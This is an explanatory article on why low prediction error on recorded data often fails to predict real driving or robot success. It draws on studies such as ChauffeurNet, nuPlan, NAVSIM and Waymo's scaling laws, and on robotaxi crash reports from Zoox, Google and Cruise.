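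The method assumes that each input describes one separate thing, which is not true of the pixels in a camera image. For the Atari games, the team first had to use another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Like DAgger, the method requires letting imperfect policies act.

### ChauffeurNet: hiding the past and inventing mistakes

Engineers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, met the same problem with real driving data. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving. A separate perception system drew the scene from above, with lanes, traffic lights and boxes for other road users, so the network did not have to interpret camera images. The network predicted the path the car should take. One of its inputs was a trail of dots showing where the car had been over the past eight seconds.

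The trail let the network "cheat", as the engineers put it. When a human driver slows for a stop sign, the dots in the trail get closer together, and a network can learn to rely on that spacing as its cue to stop. When the network is driving, nobody has slowed the car beforehand, so the cue never appears and the car doesn't stop. The engineers therefore showed the network only the car's current position in a random half of the training examples.

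They still found that imitation alone was insufficient, so they made two more changes. First, they altered recorded paths by moving the midpoint up to half a metre along each axis and turning the car by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back to the original destination. This resembles Pomerleau's shifted images, except that some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road. Second, they added training penalties for overlapping another road user, leaving the road or straying from the intended path. The recordings contained no collisions, so the collision penalty would have had little effect without the altered paths. In the final version, they also switched off the imitation part of the training objective for a random half of the examples.

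In closed-loop simulation, even the basic network, without these two changes, handled stop signs, red lights and lane following. The versions differed in harder tests, each with 20 variations. The basic network hit a parked car about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it, while the final version hit it 10% of the time. When the car started off-centre before a bend, the basic network never recovered. With altered paths added, it recovered in half of the cases, and the final version recovered in all of them. But the final version was worse than a simpler variant at following a slow car, because in two cases it tried to pass and clipped the edge of the road.

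On 10,000 held-out examples of human driving, the basic network matched the human's path more closely than the final version did, so anyone choosing between them by an open-loop test would have chosen the basic network, which drove worse.

All the networks in this comparison trained with the trail hidden half the time, so the results do not show how much hiding it helped. A more direct check was to run the final network in 20 simulated scenes with and without the stop sign, and in 20 others with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly every time. De Haan's team recommended this kind of intervention, in which only the supposed cause changes.

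### The stopped car that stays stopped

Copying past motion can also prevent a car from starting. Recordings contain many nearly identical frames of the car waiting at red lights, and in almost all of them the right action is to stay put. A network can learn from this that a car at zero speed should not accelerate. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) named this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. If the speed input were removed, their network could not learn when to accelerate or brake, because it saw only one image at a time.

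The researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of driving by a programmed expert in the CARLA simulator. They attributed a failed run to inertia if the car had stood still, with no throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data, and most of the best results came from networks trained on only 10 hours. The extra hours mostly repeated common behaviour. All the data came from one small simulated town, so more varied recordings might not have had this effect.

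The researchers partly remedied this by training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. This encourages it to notice visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space ahead or the colour of a traffic light. In a new town with new weather, the share of successful runs rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still got stuck, and the paper calls the method "not a final solution". Waymo's engineers had addressed the imbalance in the training data more directly, by deleting recordings in which the car stood still for a long time.

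### Matching the leading systems without cameras

The shortcut can also distort comparisons between systems, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* They studied nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives that researchers often use to compare planners in open loop. The car is going straight in 73.9% of the data. The team built Ego-MLP, a small network that receives the car's speed, acceleration and heading and a driving command such as "turn left", but no images. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two leading camera-based networks, and with a rule that continues straight at the current speed.

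| Planner | Uses cameras | Uses the car's own motion | Average displacement error | Predicted paths that cross a curb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| Straight at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 2.93% |

Ego-MLP had the lowest displacement error, and without motion data both camera networks did worse than the rule that goes straight. The last column, a measure that Li's team introduced, shows part of what displacement error misses. Ego-MLP crossed curbs more often than either camera network did when given the same motion data.

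The team then blanked all of VAD's cameras. Its ability to detect objects fell to zero, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they halved the speed it received, the error rose to 3.19 metres. The camera result is better evidence that VAD's score depended little on seeing the road, because any planner that gets the wrong speed will misjudge where the car can be in three seconds.

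A network without cameras does badly once it has to drive. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) compares driving systems on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes with one dangerous situation on each. AD-MLP, an earlier network that uses the car's motion and past path, succeeded on none of the routes, while the best system succeeded on 72%.

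### Do newer and larger models still do this?

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that recent diffusion policies for robots often have the opposite fault, failing to learn how future actions depend on past ones. They trained policies to predict their past actions along with their future ones, and report threefold better performance for policies with long memories. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that predicting past actions does not always help, and traced some of the benefit to another part of the training procedure. Hiding the past from a policy is therefore a poor general rule, especially for tasks like those Zeng and colleagues studied, in which a robot has to remember how long it has paused.

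The shortcut persists in at least some vision-language-action driving models, large networks that take in images and text and produce actions. He, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined one with three billion parameters in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* Removing its camera image raised its displacement error on nuScenes by only 7%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. In a closed-loop test of dangerous situations, the same change lowered its safety score by 15%. The drop in that score is a rough measure of reliance on vision, since heavily blurred images lowered the score by up to 31%, more than removing the image did. Even with clear images, the model collided in 77% of the scenarios.

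Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, looked for the cause of such collisions in Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. In simulations built from real recordings, they made the car ahead stop when it had originally kept driving. The model had to brake to avoid a collision in 24 scenes. It slowed by only about 2 metres per second and hit the stopped car in 13 of them.

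The model had detected the danger. In separate CARLA scenes, a simple classifier could identify obstacles almost perfectly from the model's internal image data. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane raised the share of written reasoning that called for a stop from 10% to 99%, but barely changed the planned distance. The model could also brake. When the researchers gave the path-generating step the obstacle's exact position, without retraining anything, collisions fell from 13 to zero.

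The record of the car's recent motion did strongly affect the plan. On 120 clips of unusual events, removing that record changed the planned forward movement about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. As with VAD, some of this effect is unavoidable, because a plan has to start from the car's current speed.

Changing the network's design may help. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) presents AdaptiveAD, which has a separate branch that plans from the surroundings without the car's motion data. Its developers report that it relies less on the shortcut. But withholding those data does not guarantee safe driving. Cercola's team also tested VaVAM, which plans from video and receives no explicit speed input, and it collided on the same scenes as Alpamayo-1.5, at the same rate.

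All the hazards in these experiments were simulated, partly because real recordings contain so few. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of frames in nuScenes in which a car is still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed. Human drivers usually avoid that situation, so a model could fail in all of those frames and still have a low average error.

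## Forty-five driving networks: test-set error compared with actual driving

The previous section described networks that scored well on recordings and drove badly, but those cases do not show how often this happens. An engineer choosing among ten networks needs to know whether the one with the lowest error will usually drive best. In a 2018 study, Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks in the CARLA simulator and compared each one's error on held-out recordings with how often it reached its destination.

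### Steering error and completed trips

The networks varied in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving by a programmed expert. Each network controlled only the steering angle, based on a camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left". The expert, which had access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian, supplied the throttle and brake settings.

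Each evaluation consisted of 25 trips through a town with traffic, and the main results come from a town and weather that were new to the networks. The researchers measured how closely error and success were related using a correlation coefficient, which is 0 if two quantities have no linear relation and 1 or −1 if a straight line fits them perfectly. Lower error should go with higher success, so the expected correlations are negative, and the table leaves out the minus signs.

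| Recordings used for the test | How the steering error is counted | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera, ordinary driving | Squared error | 0.39 |
| Front camera, with noise added to the steering | Squared error | 0.54 |
| Front and side cameras | Squared error | 0.77 |
| Front camera, ordinary driving | Absolute error | 0.61 |
| Front camera, ordinary driving | Share of frames too far off, relative to the expert's angle | 0.64 |
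| Front camera, ordinary driving | Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |

Squared error on ordinary recordings, the usual test, was the worst predictor of driving success. It accounted for only about 15% of the variation in success (0.39 squared). Adding side cameras to the test raised the share to 59%. Those cameras faced 30 degrees left and right, so their images resemble what a car sees when it is pointing the wrong way. The noise served a similar purpose, since software sometimes disturbed the expert's steering and the recordings then showed the expert recovering. Pomerleau and NVIDIA had added off-centre views to their training data, and these results suggest that test data should include them too.

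Counting errors differently also helped. The two best measures in the table leave out small errors, which may only make the car wobble slightly. Giving more weight to errors at high speed brought no improvement. Neither did adding up errors over successive frames, which was tried because a steady pull to one side should be more dangerous than errors that cancel out.

To imitate an engineer's choice between designs, the researchers also varied one design decision at a time, such as the number of layers, and checked whether the network with the lowest error was also the best driver. Choosing by squared error identified the best driver in 6 of 12 cases (six decisions in each of two towns), when random picks would have been right in about 4. Choosing by the measure based on relative error was right in 10.

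Some of this mismatch comes from noise in the driving test. In one comparison, a network completed 19 trips in the training town (76%), while another with twice its squared error completed 23 (92%). A gap of four trips could easily arise by chance. Such noise lowers any correlation, however good the error measure is.

The correlations have other limitations. For each error measure, the researchers excluded the half of the networks that scored worst on it, so the six correlations do not all describe the same networks. Narrowing the range also tends to lower a correlation, so ordinary error may be better at identifying very bad networks than 0.39 implies. The team scored each network at up to 11 stages of training and plotted each stage as a separate point, although successive versions of one network are hardly independent. All the driving was simulated, and Codevilla's team expected the weak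 relation, but not necessarily the exact figures, to carry over to real cars.

### Two networks with similar error

Two of the networks had similar prediction error but drove very differently. Model 1 was trained on the front camera alone with squared error, and Model 2 on three cameras with absolute error. When their steering was plotted over time, both often departed from the expert, and neither looked obviously better. In the driving tests, Model 2 completed most of its trips, while Model 1 went straight for a while and then crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

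One clue in the plot was a large error that Model 1 made during a turn. But an error that lasts half a second affects only 5 of the 600 frames in a minute of driving, so it barely changes the average. The team found a similar pattern in recordings of real driving, where two networks from another group chose the right action in 78.0% and 83.3% of frames overall, but in only 32.4% and 50.7% of frames in turns. Nobody tested those two networks by having them drive a car, so the study doesn't show whether the larger gap between them in turns was a better guide to how well they would drive.

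### Matching the human driver in nuPlan

CARLA's towns are artificial, whereas the nuPlan benchmark builds its tests from 1,300 hours of recorded real driving, cut into 15-second scenarios. Planners receive an exact map and the exact position of every road user, so the benchmark tests only planning. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planned path matches the human driver's over the next eight seconds. Two closed-loop scores measure safety, progress and comfort while the planner drives. One test replays the other traffic from the recording, and the other uses traffic that reacts to the planner. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces the closed-loop score for that scenario to zero.

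*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared learned planners with planners that follow hand-written rules. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | How it works | Open loop | Log replay | Reactive agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned; receives only the route's centreline and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
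| Urban Driver | Learned; receives the map and other road users | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned; does not receive the car's own motion | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules for following the car ahead at a safe distance | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules; simulates 15 possible plans and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned correction to the later part of its path | 84 | 93 | 92 |

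PDM-Open matched human drivers best but drove poorly. Much like Ego-MLP on nuScenes, it had no information about other cars. IDM, a rule-based planner more than twenty years old, matched humans worst but drove better than any purely learned planner in the comparison. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which sharply lowered its open-loop score, although it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane, but within half a second of taking control it was extending its own small errors, and it eventually left the road.

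Another experiment reproduced the problem of copied motion. When Dauner's team gave a version of PDM-Open two seconds of the car's past motion, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its score with reactive agents fell from 51 to 38.

PDM-Hybrid shows most clearly that the open-loop score can change without any change in driving. The simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, and PDM-Hybrid changes PDM-Closed's plan only after that point. The two therefore drive identically, but PDM-Hybrid's open-loop score is twice as high. Dauner and colleagues added the correction because the 2023 nuPlan competition, which an early version of PDM-Hybrid won, ranked entries by the average of all three scores.

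The competition results show that a system can match human driving closely and also drive well. Among the leading entries that Dauner and colleagues list, the one with the highest open-loop score, 88, also scored 85 and 82 in closed loop. According to them, all the top entries combined learned forecasts with rules or other processing that corrected the plan. The systems that drove poorly had learned only to match recordings. Urban Driver, for example, scored 86 in open loop and about 70 in closed loop on the competition's test.

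The closed-loop tests may also favour rule-based planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because a similar model controls the reactive agents. Any such advantage must be small, because IDM scored almost the same with log replay, which does not use that model. A more serious concern is that PDM-Closed chooses among its plans with a formula close to the benchmark's scoring formula, which partly explains its score of 93.

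### More accurate forecasts of other road users

The same doubt applies to prediction modules. Developers rank them by displacement error, and leading entries on public leaderboards are often only centimetres apart. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected several of these modules to two planners and ran them with log replay in 50 nuPlan scenes. They chose scenes in which the car and another road user were due to reach the same spot at nearly the same time.

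The most accurate of the six networks, Wayformer, had an average error of 0.50 metres on its test data. MTR-Mini, a version of another network with 86% of its parameters removed, came fifth with 0.64 metres. With one of the planners, which prepares separate plans for different possible forecasts, MTR-Mini had the best driving score, 0.850 out of 1, and Wayformer scored 0.837. The car collided in one scene when it used MTR-Mini's forecasts and in three when it used Wayformer's. These differences are too small to establish that MTR-Mini is better, but they give no sign that Wayformer's 14 centimetres of extra accuracy improved the driving.

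The other planner uses only the single most likely forecast. It scored 0.697 when it assumed that everyone would keep their current speed and direction, the same as with MTR-Mini and better than the 0.654 it got with Wayformer. But it also collided most often with that assumption, in 9 of the 50 scenes. The more sophisticated planner got its worst score, 0.748, with crude forecasts, so accuracy matters up to a point.

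Displacement error misses at least two things that affect a planner. The usual version scores only the closest of a network's six predictions, but a planner has to act before it is clear which one that is. It also scores each forecast separately, so it doesn't measure whether forecasts stay consistent as the car receives new ones several times a second. A network called Autobot often switched between forecasts for the same vehicle, which forced the simpler planner to keep changing its plan and made the driving jerky.

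Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, studied a more basic reason for the mismatch. A forecast changes what the car does, which changes how nearby drivers respond, so the traffic differs somewhat with each prediction module. The team ran eight forecasting methods with two planners in a simulator where other road users react to the car. Prediction error on fixed recordings had no significant correlation with driving quality in the expected direction, but the same error measured during the drives correlated strongly with it.

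The team calculates that this feedback accounts for 77% of the mismatch with one planner and 70% with the other. The same method also attributes 70% of the mismatch with the first planner to letting a network make several forecasts instead of one, so these percentages are not shares of a whole. Tran and colleagues also found that moment-to-moment changes in forecasts did little harm, contrary to what Bouzidi's team saw with its simpler planner.

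Computing time also affected driving, but displacement error on recordings doesn't measure it. When the simulator ran in real time, the best results came from assuming that other road users would keep their speed, which takes about a millisecond to calculate. The two slowest methods took about a quarter of a second and produced the worst driving. When the simulator slowed down to allow for computing time, all the learned methods improved, and one did better than the constant-speed assumption.

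### Scoring a plan by its consequences

If distance from the human's path is the wrong thing to measure, developers can instead check whether a plan would cause a crash. NAVSIM, a more recent benchmark, does this without simulating a whole drive. A system sees a recorded scene and plans the next four seconds once. Software then checks that plan against the recorded movements of everyone else and calculates the PDM Score, which shares its name with the planners from Dauner's team:

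PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the formula, so failing either can reduce the score to zero. The bracket is a weighted average of time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). A safe, comfortable plan that earns 0.8 for progress scores (5 + 2 + 4)/12, or 0.92. With half as much progress it would still score 0.75, but if it hit another car it could score 0. Unlike displacement error, the formula does not penalise a safe plan for using a different lane from the human driver.

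*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares published results on NAVSIM with closed-loop results on Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of a route a system completes by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. The comparison uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the systems in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

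The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score across seven systems. A negative correlation is expected, since lower error should mean better driving, but one this weak could easily arise by chance. The seven pairs of figures in the paper give a correlation of only −0.14. UniAD had the lowest error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

For the PDM Score, the rank correlation is 0.90 across eight systems:

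| System | PDM Score | Progress (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

Three of the 28 pairs are in the wrong order, and two of those involve SafeDrive. The paper attributes SafeDrive's low driving score to excessive caution, which barely lowers a NAVSIM score but can lead to penalties for slow driving in Bench2Drive. The evidence for this is weak. SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, both of which drove better. The version of the driving score in the table also leaves out penalties for slow driving, which Bench2Drive reports separately. Nobody tested the explanation by making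 SafeDrive less cautious.

Eight systems are enough to show that the PDM Score is related to driving, but too few to show how closely. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.53 to 0.98. Much of the agreement also comes from the three weakest systems, which both benchmarks rank last. Among the other five, which a developer would find hard to choose between, the rank correlation is only 0.6. Repeated Bench2Drive runs of the same system can differ by about 5 points, nearly as much as the 6-point gap between the top two systems.

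The figures of −0.36 and 0.90 also come from different sets of systems and different versions of the driving score, so comparing them directly exaggerates what the experiment can show. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both sets. The PDM Score ranks those three correctly by driving quality, while displacement error ranks them in reverse order. This supports the PDM Score, but with only three systems.

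The score may also become less informative as developers use it more. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes systems that use the PDM Score as a training reward. A system can then learn whatever raises the score, including habits that do not help in closed-loop driving. A model can similarly adapt to a test set that its developers consult too often.

### Waymo's evidence that lower error means better driving

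The best evidence for open-loop testing comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks of one basic design, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each network predicted the movements of up to eight road users at once and was trained to minimise the log loss on the recorded movements.

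With more computing for training, and with the network and the data growing in suitable proportion, the loss fell along a smooth curve. Displacement error improved too. The team then trained the networks briefly to plan a route for one car and let them drive in simulation for 30 seconds at a time, among a mixture of replayed and reactive road users. The number of failed runs, written η, followed a similar curve:

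η = a·Cᵇ + K

C is the amount of computing used in training, b is a negative number, and K is the level of failures that more computing would not remove. Each doubling of C removes the same fraction of the failures above K. Within this family, one could expect a network with lower loss to drive better, and Baniodeh and colleagues concluded that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

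This does not contradict the earlier studies, which compared networks with different designs, training data or training objectives. A network can reach a lower displacement error by driving better or by relying on a shortcut, and the error does not show which. When developers only enlarge one design, its shortcuts may stay much the same, so a lower error is more likely to reflect better driving. This explanation is plausible, but Waymo's team did not test other designs to check it.

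The result also has limits. A run counted as a failure if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Two of these three conditions measure resemblance to the human, as the loss does, so some agreement between loss and failures is expected. The team also used closed-loop simulation to tune every network to a similar level of assertiveness before counting failures, so an engineer with only the recordings could not have reproduced the curve. Finally, although the trend is smooth across a more than hundredfold range of computing, the better of two nearly equal networks may still have the higher loss.

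*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that both the open-loop losses and the closed-loop results of a behaviour-cloning network mostly followed curves of the same form as the number of recorded training scenes increased. Results for reversing were erratic because so few scenes contained it.

### Choosing a robot policy by its validation loss

Developers of robot arms face a similar choice when they train a policy, because training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints. They usually keep the one with the lowest validation loss, which is the loss on held-out demonstrations. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), a benchmark study known as robomimic, compared six learning methods on five simulated and three real tasks. According to Cowling's *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026),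 robomimic found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best one.

Cowling's own experiment used a cheap robot arm that had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, with one kind trained on two versions of the data. Cowling then measured the error of 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared it with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm.

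Among policies trained on all 200 demonstrations, those with higher error tended to succeed more often, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between error and success. The policy with the lowest error in the study, a diffusion policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never moved. The human demonstrators had often paused before starting, and the policy had apparently learned to stay still, like the cars in the previous section that would not start. Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the arm eventually moves in every one of them. When Cowling cut the opening pauses from the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70.

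Part of the reversal comes from the way Cowling measured error. The policies carry out different numbers of actions between observations, and error grows the further ahead a policy predicts, so the diffusion policy's short sequences gave it an advantage. Comparing SmolVLA with π0.5 is fairer because both act for 50 steps at a time. Their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of that gap came from attempts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%.

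Within each kind of policy, lower error went with more success, but the number of demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, error was not useful for predicting which would do better. Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations, differing only in their random starting values, had errors within about 1% of each other, but they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts.

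In a larger simulated study, *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored 27 robot policies on 49 tasks and found that the reliability of validation error depends on what developers change. When policies differed only in how long they had trained, ordinary validation error ranked them perfectly by success. When they differed only in the amount of training data, policies with lower error tended to succeed less often (rank correlation 0.90 across five policies). Keeping to one design, as Waymo's team did, therefore doesn't ensure that validation error is reliable.

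Huang's team thought that ordinary error gave too much weight to moments that hardly matter. An arm carrying a bottle can take many equally good paths, but it must close its gripper in the right place. The team had an AI model mark the critical moments in each demonstration, such as grasping and inserting, and counted errors only there. The method also allows for small differences in timing and smooths predictions as the robot would when running. Across all 27 policies, the new measure had a rank correlation with success of −0.87, compared with −0.61 for ordinary error. In each of six comparisons, the policy that scored best on the new measure was also the best in practice. On five tasks that the policies had not trained on, the correlation was −0.69, compared with −0.36 for ordinary error, although many of the policies almost never succeeded at those tasks, which made them hard to rank by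 any measure.

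## The Zoox crash in Las Vegas: predicting a driver who reacts to you

Bouzidi's and Tran's teams studied forecasting failures in simulation, but forecasts have also failed on public roads. On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, hit a passenger car in Las Vegas after wrongly predicting that the car would pull out. No one was hurt.

### From the crash to the software update

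Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the fault. A robotaxi travelling above 40 mph may encounter a vehicle edging out of a driveway, at right angles to the road, towards its lane. The robotaxi may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle will continue into the lane. It may then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time if the vehicle stops instead.

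A company statement reprinted in James (2025), *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*, describes how the robotaxi moved before the crash, a detail missing from the filing. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed down and steered to the right. But the car stopped in the shoulder lane, "fully yielding" to the robotaxi, which braked hard and still hit it. Both vehicles had minor damage.

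The two accounts differ on how fast the car was moving. Zoox wrote in its statement that the car was "quickly approaching" the lane. The filing describes vehicles that creep forward, and NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), the letter acknowledging the recall, describes one that "slowly approaches". The difference matters because it would be more reasonable to expect a fast-moving car to pull out than a creeping one.

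Zoox gave no reason for the 40 mph condition. One likely reason is that braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 45 mph needs more than three times the distance it would need at 25 mph. At low speed, the robotaxi could make the same wrong prediction and still have room to stop.

| Date in April 2025 | What Zoox did |
|---|---|
| 8 | Paused all driverless operations after the crash |
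| 10 | Concluded from simulation and analysis that the fault occurs only above 40 mph, and restarted service in areas with lower maximum speeds |
| 11 | Confirmed the cause, and began testing a software update in simulation and in test vehicles with human drivers |
| 13 | Reported the crash to NHTSA |
| 15 | Verified the update through its safety clearance process |
| 16–17 | Installed the update on every Zoox vehicle on public roads, and resumed service everywhere |
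| 17 and 23 | Held safety committee meetings, which led to the decision to file a recall |

The recall covered 270 vehicles, including test cars with human drivers, and software used since August 2024. Every vehicle already had the update when Zoox filed its report, so the recall required no further repairs. The report gives no test results and does not explain how the other driver behaved in the simulations.

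### Did the driver stop because of the robotaxi?

Zoox's filing establishes that the prediction was wrong and too confident, but not that the robotaxi influenced the other driver. The word "yielding" in the company's statement suggests that the driver stopped to let the robotaxi pass, but the driver may have intended all along to stop at the edge of the lane. The driver may also have stopped because they saw the robotaxi slow down and turn towards the car, in which case the robotaxi's attempt to avoid a collision would have helped to cause it.

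Zoox did not explain why the robotaxi steered right. The robotaxi may have expected the car to continue across its path and steered to pass behind it. If the car stopped, that manoeuvre would take the robotaxi towards it. This interpretation fits the company's account.

No recording of the crash can show whether the robotaxi's movements mattered, because that depends on what the driver would have done if the robotaxi had held its course. Engineers can rely less on predicting such reactions by choosing a plan that is safe whether the other car stops or continues. One of the planners that Bouzidi's team tested prepares for several forecasts in this way. But such a planner is unlikely to allow for a stop if the forecast gives it almost no probability.

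Braking early is also risky, because the people behind must react to it. Shepardson, reporting the recall for Reuters, noted that NHTSA had closed a separate investigation of 258 Zoox vehicles that same April. The agency had opened it after two Zoox vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists hit them from behind and were hurt.

### A bus that kept going and a car that went straight

Nine years earlier, on 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, made the opposite mistake. Government Technology reported that the car had moved to the right of a queue to turn right at a traffic light, but sandbags blocked its way. It then tried to re-enter the lane as a bus came up from behind. According to AP, Google said its car had predicted that the bus would yield. The bus kept going at about 15 mph, and the car, moving at 2 mph, struck its side. Nobody was hurt. Google accepted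 some responsibility, and KQED reported that this was the first crash in which the company acknowledged a mistake by its car.

The human test driver had made the same prediction, and a person watching for errors is unlikely to catch one they share. According to Google's accident report, quoted by Live Science, the driver saw the bus in the mirror and believed it would stop or slow down. The collision came about three seconds later.

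The third case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes a crash on 3 June 2022, when a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The Cruise car predicted that the other car would turn right, into its path, and braked hard in the middle of the junction. The other car instead left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear. *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash* (McFarland, 2022) reported major damage and minor injuries.

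The police found the speeding driver most at fault. Cruise switched off this type of left turn until it had updated the software on 6 July, and then filed a recall for 80 vehicles, the first by any robotaxi operator. In Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the company explained that NHTSA had suggested a recall notice as the way to inform the public. (A much more serious Cruise crash followed in 2023.)

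Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic, but did not say how many of those turns used the recalled software, which had been in service for only three weeks. Cruise also concluded that the new software would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. That conclusion depends on what the speeding driver would have done if the Cruise car had taken that path. The driver may have swerved out of the turning lane because the Cruise car had stopped ahead, or may have planned to go straight all along.

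Google's car predicted that a bus driver would yield, but the driver did not. Zoox's robotaxi made the opposite error, predicting that a driver would continue when the driver actually yielded. Engineers therefore cannot solve the problem just by programming the car to predict that nobody will give way. That would have kept Google's car out of the bus's path, but Zoox's robotaxi made much the same prediction before its crash.

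### A forecast that is right on average and wrong for every choice

A forecasting network learns from recordings of what other road users did. These recordings are plentiful, and they need no hand labelling because they show where everyone went, as a Zoox manager explains in Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything, everywhere, all at once*. But each recording shows only what happened after the action the recording vehicle took, while a planner choosing between two actions needs a prediction of what would follow each.

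Suppose that a car is waiting to join a busy road. In this invented example, approaching drivers yield 90% of the time if the car edges forward and 10% of the time if it waits. The human drivers in the log edged forward a quarter of the time, so the share of cases in the log in which somebody yielded is:

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

A network that is not given the car's next move learns to forecast a 30% chance that the other driver will yield. The actual chance is 10% if the car waits and 90% if it edges forward. A held-out test would not reveal the error, because drivers yield in 30% of the test cases too, and more recordings of the same kind would only make the 30% estimate more precise. A planner that required an 80% chance before moving would wait indefinitely, which would reduce the actual rate of yielding to 10%, even though edging forward would have raised the chance to 90%.

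Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) described the planner's question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*. The team, most of whom worked at Waymo, trained a network on 19 million recorded scenes. In 95% of the training examples, the network received the path that one vehicle went on to take and had to predict how the others would move. In the other 5%, it had to predict without that path, so the same network could make both kinds of forecast.

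Giving the network the first vehicle's path reduced its average error by 10%, with each prediction weighted by the probability the network gave it. The more common measure, the error of the closest of six predictions, fell by only 3%, so it doesn't reflect most of this improvement.

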